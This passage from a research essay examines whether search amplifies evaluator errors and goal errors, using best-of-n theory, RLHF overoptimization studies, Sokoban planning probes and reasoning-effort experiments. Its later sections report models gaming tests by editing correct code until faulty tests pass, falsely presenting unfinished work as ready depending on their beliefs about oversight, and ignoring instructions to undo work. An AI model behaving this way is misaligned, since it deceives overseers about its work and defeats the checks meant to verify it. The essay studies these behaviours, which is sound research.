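A high value of $C$ means poor coverage. If $\pi^*$ is the base policy restricted to good answers, and 1 in 100 of the base policy's outputs is good, then $C$ is 100.

Let $\varepsilon^2$ be the evaluator's average squared error on base outputs. For any method of choosing among sampled outputs, Huang and colleagues proved that there is a case in which it falls short of $\pi^*$ by at least

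$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2},$$

provided that $C$ is at least 16. With a squared error of 0.01, the shortfall is 0.10 at a coverage of 16 and 0.25 at a coverage of 100.

A small average error can hide large errors on a few outputs. An evaluator that is exactly right on 99% of base outputs can be wrong by a full point on the other 1% and still have an average squared error of 0.01. If the good answers are in that 1%, the scores may be useless for finding them. This is a worst case, and a real evaluator's errors may fall somewhere less harmful.

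For best-of-n, the shortfall is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R\,C\ln(R/\varepsilon)}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2},$$

where $R$ is the maximum reward and $n$ is large enough for the bound to apply. The first term shrinks as more draws turn up better answers. The second grows as they turn up more of the evaluator's mistakes. Beyond a critical n, the second term dominates and the guarantee gets worse. Huang and colleagues also proved that the loss can really happen, by constructing cases where best-of-n falls short by about $\sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$, ignoring logarithms.

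The critical n grows roughly as $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$, so an evaluator with a tenth of the typical error could be used with about 4.6 times as many draws. But the theorem doesn't imply that every imperfect evaluator has a turning point. The noisy but harmless evaluator described earlier, for example, has none.

Squared error is also an awkward measure here. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, note that doubling all of an evaluator's scores changes its squared error but not which answer wins. They instead measure how often the evaluator and the true reward disagree about which of two base outputs is better, and they judge results by how often the chosen answer beats a base output. By these measures, no method can do better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n, but best-of-n can still do worse when n is too large.

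### Two reward models at the same distance

Huang and colleagues also tested best-of-n on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems with known answers. They generated about 20,000 answers to each problem and drew subsets of up to 8,192. When they picked the answer scored highest by OASST, a small reward model with 1.4 billion parameters, accuracy rose and then fell as the subsets grew. The table shows the percentage change in accuracy from one draw to 8,192.

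| Model that wrote the answers | OASST chooses | ArmoRM, a larger reward model, chooses |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | −5.6% | +13.1% |
| Mistral-7B | −12.1% | +63.7% |

These are relative changes, so a drop of 12.1% would lower an accuracy of 50% to about 44%. Both drops are about five or six times their standard errors.

When answers rarely repeat, the KL divergence of best-of-n depends only on n, so best-of-n moved the outputs about 8 nats from the base policy with both reward models. Accuracy fell with one reward model and rose with the other, so distance from the base policy can't explain the fall on its own.

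### Moving the outputs without the evaluator

A *matched-shift arm* moves the outputs as far in KL as the search does, but without using the evaluator. This is easy with best-of-n because any other score that ranks the same draws without ties gives the same divergence, although the choice of score still matters.

The defective evaluator described earlier overrates one bad output in a thousand by 8 points. Best-of-1,000 sampling on its scores moves the policy by a KL divergence of about 5.9 nats and produces a signed gap of 5.32. If researchers instead assigned a fixed random number to every possible output and kept the draw with the highest number, the policy would move just as far. But the gap would stay at 0.01 because the chosen outputs would be ordinary, which shows that a large KL divergence does not by itself make outputs unfamiliar.

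A better arm would keep the most unusual draw, for example the one whose words are least probable on average under the base policy. If the defective outputs were also the most unusual, this arm would keep one 63% of the time, and the gap would be about 5.1.

A large gap in this arm would show that the evaluator is unreliable on unusual outputs, however they are found. The search would still contribute to the problem because it leads to such outputs. A small gap would show that selecting on the evaluator's score finds errors that unusualness alone does not explain. Some of those errors could be random noise that happened to raise the score, so the noise-matched arm would still be necessary. Neither result would show whether the evaluator's goal is wrong.

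### Comparing outputs with the same score

Researchers can also check whether the evaluator is less accurate on searched outputs than on base outputs with the same proxy score, much as Langevin and colleagues did with molecules. With the noisy evaluator, base outputs that score 2 have an average true quality of 1.6. Suppose a policy is trained on that evaluator, and its outputs that score 2 average only 0.9. The evaluator overrates these outputs by 0.7 more than the base outputs, so training has reached outputs that it scores less accurately. If they also averaged 1.6, training would only have made high scores more common, and any fall in quality would come from errors that existed before the search.

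Best-of-n always passes this test. Its shift consists entirely of selection for higher scores, so researchers can't remove the shift without removing the selection.

### Retraining on searched outputs

In another design, researchers label the outputs of a strong search, retrain the evaluator on them, freeze it again and repeat the sweep from the base policy. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) did this for four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, using a 410-million-parameter policy, 70-million-parameter reward models and a 7-billion-parameter gold model that supplied the labels. In each round, they collected preferences on 1,000 instructions and then ran 6,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

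In the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a KL of about 200 nats and became negative. By the fourth round, it stayed positive even at high KL, though slight overoptimization remained.

The best results came from combining the labels from all rounds, which also gave later evaluators more data. But the collapse also disappeared when each evaluator learned only from the latest round, with the same number of instructions as the first. The source of the labels therefore mattered as well as their number. (This version had four random seeds, while most of the others had eight.)

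The improvement shows that the first evaluator lacked information about the outputs the search found. It doesn't show that the evaluator had the right goal, because new labels can also correct a wrong one. A decline that persists after retraining would be just as ambiguous, since the next search can move to outputs that the new labels don't cover. Wolf and colleagues saw signs of this in every round, as the distributions of proxy and gold scores diverged again at high KL.

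Ackermann and colleagues retrained the evaluator without any new labels by giving more weight to old comparisons between answers that the policy had become more likely to write. If the policy had become twice as likely to write each of two answers, their comparison counted four times as much.

In a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, the reward model was a very small network. As the policy moved, the network became worse at ranking pairs of the policy's actions, and true reward rose and then fell. Reweighting the same labels let the policy keep improving, and it was close to optimal after three rounds. The labels already contained the necessary information, but the network had used its limited capacity to fit the wrong region.

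The results with language models are harder to interpret. On a summarization task, the win rate of a 1-billion-parameter model rose from 62.9% to 73.6% over three rounds, but Ackermann and colleagues also reset the KL penalty's reference to the latest policy after each round, which can help by itself. They tested this change separately, but with only one seed.

| Training method | Win rate |
|---|---|
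| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| New penalty reference, original reward model | 67.5% |
| Full method, two rounds | 68.6% |
| Full method, three rounds | 71.7% |

Most of the gain came from the penalty. Ackermann and colleagues also raised the weights to the power 0.001 to keep them stable, so even a comparison that had become $e^{100}$ times as likely would count at most about 11% more. An arm that retrained the reward model with equal weights would show whether the reweighting had any effect.

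### Penalizing unfamiliar outputs

If unfamiliar outputs cause the decline, penalizing them should remove it. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) gives some reason to expect this. It reports that, across 15 datasets and four language models, responses that exploited a reward model were outliers in the reward model's internal features.

*From Curiosity to Caution* tests such a penalty with best-of-n, adapting the principle of pessimism from offline reinforcement learning. The researchers trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. The network predicts poorly on answers unlike those, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. Each answer's final score is

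$$\hat{r}(y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(y) - T(y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ stands for the features, $P$ for the predictions and $\lambda$ for the strength of the penalty.

A 3-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers, and OASST was again the reward model. The table gives the highest accuracy at any n, followed by the accuracy at n = 512, both in percent.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
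|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 → 71.5 | 11.5 → 8.5 | 17.3 → 1.7 |
| Reward model and penalty | 82.6 → 81.1 | 12.3 → 10.1 | 18.5 → 11.0 |
| Penalty only | 81.3 → 80.3 | 13.6 → 11.9 | 22.9 → 22.1 |

On GSM8K, the penalty removed most of the decline, which fits the idea that the reward model fails on unfamiliar answers. But choosing the most familiar answer, with no reward model, worked nearly as well on GSM8K and better on the other two tests (last row), which suggests another explanation.

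The penalty must therefore contain information about which answers are right. All three methods return the same single answer at n = 1, so the reward model's peak accuracy is at least as high as the accuracy of one draw. On BigBench-Hard, the penalty alone beat that peak by 5.6 points. The penalty may favour answers in the required format, which are more often correct. In one example, a wrong answer that also broke the formatting rule ranked first of 1,000 under the reward model and 996th with the penalty. So adding the penalty is partly like adding a second, better evaluator.

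A penalty based on the features of a random network helped much less. At a strength of 0.8, accuracy at n = 512 was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% with the main penalty and 71.2% with no penalty. Random features may be a poor measure of unfamiliarity, or the main penalty may work because it carries information about quality.

The remaining decline on BigBench-Hard doesn't prove that the reward model has the wrong goal either. The network had learned only from maths problems, so its errors may not measure unfamiliarity on such different questions.

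Penalties can also work by weakening the search. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) describes a method that steers text generation towards a high reward. When the steering was strong, GPT-4 judged the responses to be at least as good as the base policy's less than 40% of the time. Capping the reward model's score tightly enough prevented this decline, even though a cap doesn't measure how familiar a response is.

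The remedy Huang and colleagues propose is similarly ambiguous. It penalizes distance from the base policy, but in effect it chooses among the sampled answers by score alone, less strictly than best-of-n does. With OASST on GSM8K, it turned the 12.1% loss for Mistral-7B into a 4.2% gain. With ArmoRM, it reduced the gain from 63.7% to 53.2%, as we would expect from a weaker search on a good evaluator.

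A more convincing test would use a penalty that does no better than a random draw when used alone. It would also compare runs with and without the penalty at equal proxy scores, to account for the penalty weakening selection. If the decline disappeared, unfamiliar outputs would probably be the cause. If it remained, the evaluator might be wrong about familiar outputs too, or the penalty might have missed the unfamiliar outputs causing the decline.

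## Testing goals learned inside an agent

A goal that an agent learns in training is part of the same network that perceives the world and chooses actions, so researchers can't copy it, freeze it and use it to score any output, as they can with a reward model. To run the experiment on such an agent, they have to change how hard it searches while keeping its goal fixed, and then check that only the search changed.

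Asking an agent about its goals is not a reliable way to test them. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), GPT-5.6 endorsed no shortcuts in 200 written dilemmas, but it cheated in 86% of 120 coding episodes where a faulty test contradicted the instructions, typically by changing correct code until the test passed. Across five models and three levels of pressure, stated willingness to cheat and actual cheating had a rank correlation of only 0.30, which could easily be due to chance.

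### Frozen weights do not guarantee a frozen goal

The same weights can produce very different behaviour in different contexts. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in coding tasks so that a program could pass only by violating its written specification. On one set of these tasks, GPT-5 cheated up to 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain any faulty test. The loosest prompt asked the model to pass all the tests, which might excuse the cheating, but the model still cheated more than 85% of the time under a version without that request.

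*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang et al., 2026) found similar variation between tasks. GPT-6 Sol cheated in every creative writing episode and in none of the software engineering tasks. The model may have wanted a high score in both cases and seen a useful shortcut only in creative writing, so the difference doesn't prove that it had two goals.

The amount of reasoning can also change which goal seems to guide a model. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) compares versions of Qwen3.5-9B fine-tuned on different shares of harmful examples. On questions about self-interest, the version trained on 75% harmful examples gave aligned answers less often than the version trained on none. The difference was 21 percentage points when neither reasoned first, and 5 points after 256 tokens of reasoning.

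Part of that reduction is a ceiling effect. The version with no harmful examples gave aligned answers 84.4% of the time without reasoning and 96.7% with 4,096 tokens, which left less room for the two versions to differ. Still, a researcher who varied reasoning length in the harmful version could not assume that its goal stayed the same at every length.

### Goal, world model or habit

Suppose an agent runs past a coin to the end of a level. It may be trying to reach the end, or it may want a coin and expect to find one there. It may also have no goal in any useful sense, only a habit of moving right. These explanations predict different behavior when the experiment changes.

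| Explanation | Change | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong goal | Give the agent exact predictions and more search | It reaches the end more reliably |
| Wrong world model | Replace its predictions with a simulator | It collects the coin |
| Habit | Start it somewhere unfamiliar | It gets stuck or wanders |

Langosco and colleagues proposed a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal or following a habit. The test compares how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing one of many possible goals with how probable it would be under a range of fixed policies that pursue no goal. In a small grid world, they applied the test to an agent that walked to where the goal had been in training. They estimated a probability above 99.9% that this agent was goal-directed, compared with 7% for an agent that had memorized one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere.

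The test can't distinguish a wrong goal from a wrong world model, because an agent that wanted the real goal but was mistaken about its location would take the same path. Behaviour also can't reveal a unique goal when the same actions serve different goals, as in CoinRun's training levels. More search helps only if it leads to situations where the candidate goals require different actions.

Language models raise the same problem. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* examines why models do things that only look like completing a task. In one test, DeepSeek v4 Pro had to make a web dashboard load faster without changing its appearance, and learned that the automated checks covered neither requirement. The researchers found that the model's beliefs about oversight influenced whether it falsely presented the work as ready, which would not be the case if the behavior were a crude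 habit.

Some models also ignored explicit instructions to undo their work, or kept optimizing after being told that no more was needed, which is hard to explain as an attempt to follow instructions. But the behaviour the researchers traced in detail, knowingly changing the dashboard's appearance and submitting it anyway, occurred in only 2 of 77 runs. This shows that such a motive is possible but doesn't establish that it is common.

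### Agents with a separate value function

Experiments on an agent with a separate value function most closely resemble the reward-model experiments, because the function gives a number for any state and researchers can freeze it. The MuZero tests with a real simulator had this structure, but the agent's goal had no known error.

The CoinRun agent had a known error, but a planner using its value function might stop at the end wall, whereas the policy ran through it. Freezing the value function holds the planner's goal constant, but that goal may differ from the original agent's.

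Other games in the CoinRun study offer errors that are easier to vary in size. In one, an agent collects keys to open chests and is rewarded only for opening chests. The agent was trained on levels with twice as many chests as keys, then tested on levels with twice as many keys as chests. It usually collected all the keys before opening the last chests, even though half of the keys were useless. This is closer to a small error than "go right" is, because keys are useful until the agent has enough to open every chest.

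In another game, a mouse had to find cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse learned to go to that corner. Langosco and colleagues then placed the cheese at random within a larger and larger region around the corner, and the mouse became better at finding cheese elsewhere. Experimenters could therefore adjust the size of the goal error by changing the size of the region.

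### Thinking time in Sokoban

Some agents plan without a separate planner. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained a recurrent network to play Sokoban, where the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one wrong push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no explicit model of the game. Its best-known version has three layers and runs through them three times before each move.

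In one experiment, researchers made trained networks stand still for up to 10 steps at the start of each level. This gave the networks more internal computation without changing their weights or the puzzle. Performance on medium-difficulty levels improved by about 5% across five networks, each tested on 5,000 levels. A simpler recurrent network did not improve.

Bush, Chung and colleagues looked for plans inside such a network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next enter and the direction in which it would next push a box off. Probes given the network's activations did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, which gave it 15 extra runs through its layers, the decoded plans became steadily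 more accurate.

The researchers then edited the plans. In 200 levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probes' directions to the activations to try to make the agent choose the long route. Edits to the third layer succeeded 98.8% of the time for the agent's own route and 80.6% for a box's route. With random directions of similar size, the figures were 27.8% and 4.1%. The decoded plans therefore helped cause the agent's behaviour.

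*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports a harder version of this test on standard levels. Edits to planned box movements had the intended effect 49% of the time on average. The paper also reports two complications with using thinking time as a measure of optimization pressure.

The agent already gives itself extra time to think by sometimes walking in a circle before touching a box, usually early in a level and when its plan is still poor. Forcing it to wait for six steps removed about 75% of the early circles. Some of the forced thinking therefore replaced thinking the agent would have done anyway, so researchers need to count both kinds.

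The other complication is that six extra thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%, but performance dropped slightly beyond 16. Nothing suggests that this agent had the wrong goal. The drop may have occurred because such long pauses put its memory into states it rarely encountered in training. A drop in performance with more thinking time is therefore weak evidence of a goal error without a comparison agent whose goal is known to be right.

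It is also unclear whether extra thinking strengthens a search for high scores. Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network does not generate several plans and pick the one with the highest value. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a different mechanism, in which the network extends plans forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. When a path fails, negative activity spreads back along it and erases the last few steps, which lets another path form. If nothing in the network scores whole plans, experimenters have no internal evaluator to hold fixed.

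These four studies tested agents trained on ordinary Sokoban, and none of the agents was known to have a wrong goal. The 2024 study cites goal misgeneralization as a reason for the research, but its experiments are about how the network plans.

### Reasoning effort in language models

Many language models let users choose how much the model reasons before answering, so experimenters can easily vary effort without changing any weights. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) measured cheating at different effort levels in eight settings. In one, a sales agent can meet its quota only by recording an invalid sale. In another, one test accepts only a wrong answer, so a program must give that answer to pass every test. The programming setting used 80 problems at each of two difficulty levels, and each result in the sales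 setting came from 100 runs.

The experiment covered six models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, including Claude Opus 4, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5. For Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Claude models, low effort meant 2,480 reasoning tokens and high effort meant 16,000. All six models cheated more often at high effort, although the error bars overlapped for three of them. If effort made no difference, six independent models would all show an increase only one time in 64. These models faced the same tasks, so their results are not fully independent and the evidence is somewhat weaker than that.

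Results varied a lot around the average. Every model cheated less at high effort in at least one setting. In the sales test, more reasoning made the Claude models cheat less but made o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro cheat more. The two Claude models had their highest cheating rates, or tied for the highest, with reasoning turned off, so their rates did not rise steadily with effort.

Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues suggest that more reasoning could give a model a chance to reconsider if cheating is its first impulse, but could make cheating easier if it takes planning. The Qwen results fit the first explanation, as does a small experiment in *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026), in which instructions to pursue profit worsened o4-mini's decisions by about 20 percentage points at low and default effort but by only about 3 at high effort. The experiment used about 420 trials across five models, with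 10 trials per condition.

Giving agents more attempts or steps, as opposed to more thinking, has made cheating worse in coding tests. In *ImpossibleBench*, allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average cheating rate on one set of tasks from 33% to 38%. It also raised the success rate on the original, solvable tasks from 80% to 83%. *SpecBench* (2026) reports that the gap between coding agents' proxy scores and real scores widened as their step budgets grew, which doesn't show that the real scores fell.

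### Effort is not the same as optimization pressure

Raising reasoning effort can replace one approach with another, unlike drawing more samples in best-of-n. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort solved tasks differently instead of just deliberating longer. On 89 tasks, GPT-5.6-sol at extra-high effort solved five that it had failed at high effort, but failed eight that it had solved there.

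More effort can make a model worse at the goal it was given. In *Lies We Can See* (2026), GPT-5-mini played an impostor who wins by eliminating the other players without being caught. At high effort, its win rate fell from 58% to 21% (5 of 24 matches) because it kept waiting for a moment with no witnesses, which gave the others time to finish their missions. An experiment on amplification therefore has to confirm that more effort raises the proxy score before treating effort as optimization pressure.

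Greater ability can also raise the cheating rate. In the programming tests, a model counted as cheating only if its program passed every test, including the faulty one, which usually required solving the real problem and then adding an exception for the faulty test. A model that solves more problems at high effort therefore has more chances to cheat, even if its willingness to cheat stays the same. Researchers can check for this by running the same problems with correct tests at every effort level. They should also check whether the extra cheating takes a consistent form, since longer reasoning tends to make errors less consistent.

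More reasoning modestly increased misbehaviour on average in one broad test and reduced other kinds of misbehaviour in narrower tests, so the available evidence doesn't show that it generally amplifies a wrong goal. Many of the models tested are old. *CheatBench* gives more recent cheating rates, from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7, and a natural next step would be to run its tasks at several effort levels.

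### A planner with a known goal error

A game like CoinRun would allow a more direct test. Researchers would train a value function on a reward of 10 for the coin plus a bonus of 0.1 for each cell the agent moves to the right. The bonus is the goal error. In training levels, the coin is at the far right, so the bonus never changes which plan is best.

In the test levels, the coin is 20 cells from the start and the level is 150 cells long. Reaching the coin ends the level, so a plan that collects the coin scores 12, and a plan that jumps over it and reaches the end scores 15. Suppose 30% of the plans proposed by the agent's policy collect the coin, 0.5% reach the end, and the rest fail early and score less than 12. The planner draws n plans of the same length, scores them with the frozen value function and carries out the one with the highest score.

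| Plans drawn | Reaches the coin | Runs to the end | Reaches the coin in the reference arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 0.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 92% | 5% | 97% |
| 100 | 61% | 39% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 99.3% | 100% |

These invented figures assume that the value function has learned its reward exactly. Success rises and then collapses as the planner considers more plans, except in the reference arm, where the planner selects plans that reach the coin. The collapse also depends on the size of the error. With a bonus of 0.05 per cell, the coin plan would score 11 and the long run 7.5, so more search would never reduce success in this level.

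A real experiment would need several safeguards.

- **A check on the goal.** Researchers can compare the value of matching states that differ only in whether the agent has the coin or in how far right it is. In the example, one coin is worth as much as 100 cells of progress. If that ratio changes in the states that a larger search reaches, the value function has not applied the same goal throughout.
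- **Exact predictions.** Using the game itself to predict the outcome of each plan rules out a wrong world model.
- **Selection by value alone.** The policy should only propose plans, so that a habit of moving right can't decide which one the agent carries out. Repeating the test with randomly generated plans would show how much the policy's habits affect the result.
- **Several error sizes.** Researchers should vary the bonus, include a version with no bonus, and add a noise-matched arm.

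In this version, the researchers choose the error. In a second version, the agent would learn its own error from training levels where the coin is usually, but not always, at the far right. Comparing matching states would then show how large the error is before the search begins. This is a better test of the original worry, but the value function's mistakes might be harder to describe.

None of the studies discussed here has run this experiment. Even a clear result would apply only to a planner that researchers attached to the agent. To test planning inside the network, researchers could train a recurrent agent like the Sokoban one on the same coin levels and vary its thinking steps. They would need a probe that detects which object the agent is heading for, and edits to confirm that the information the probe detects affects the agent's behaviour. This may be difficult. When Taufeeque and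 colleagues used a probe to change which target the Sokoban agent would fill next, the edit worked less than 5% of the time on average.
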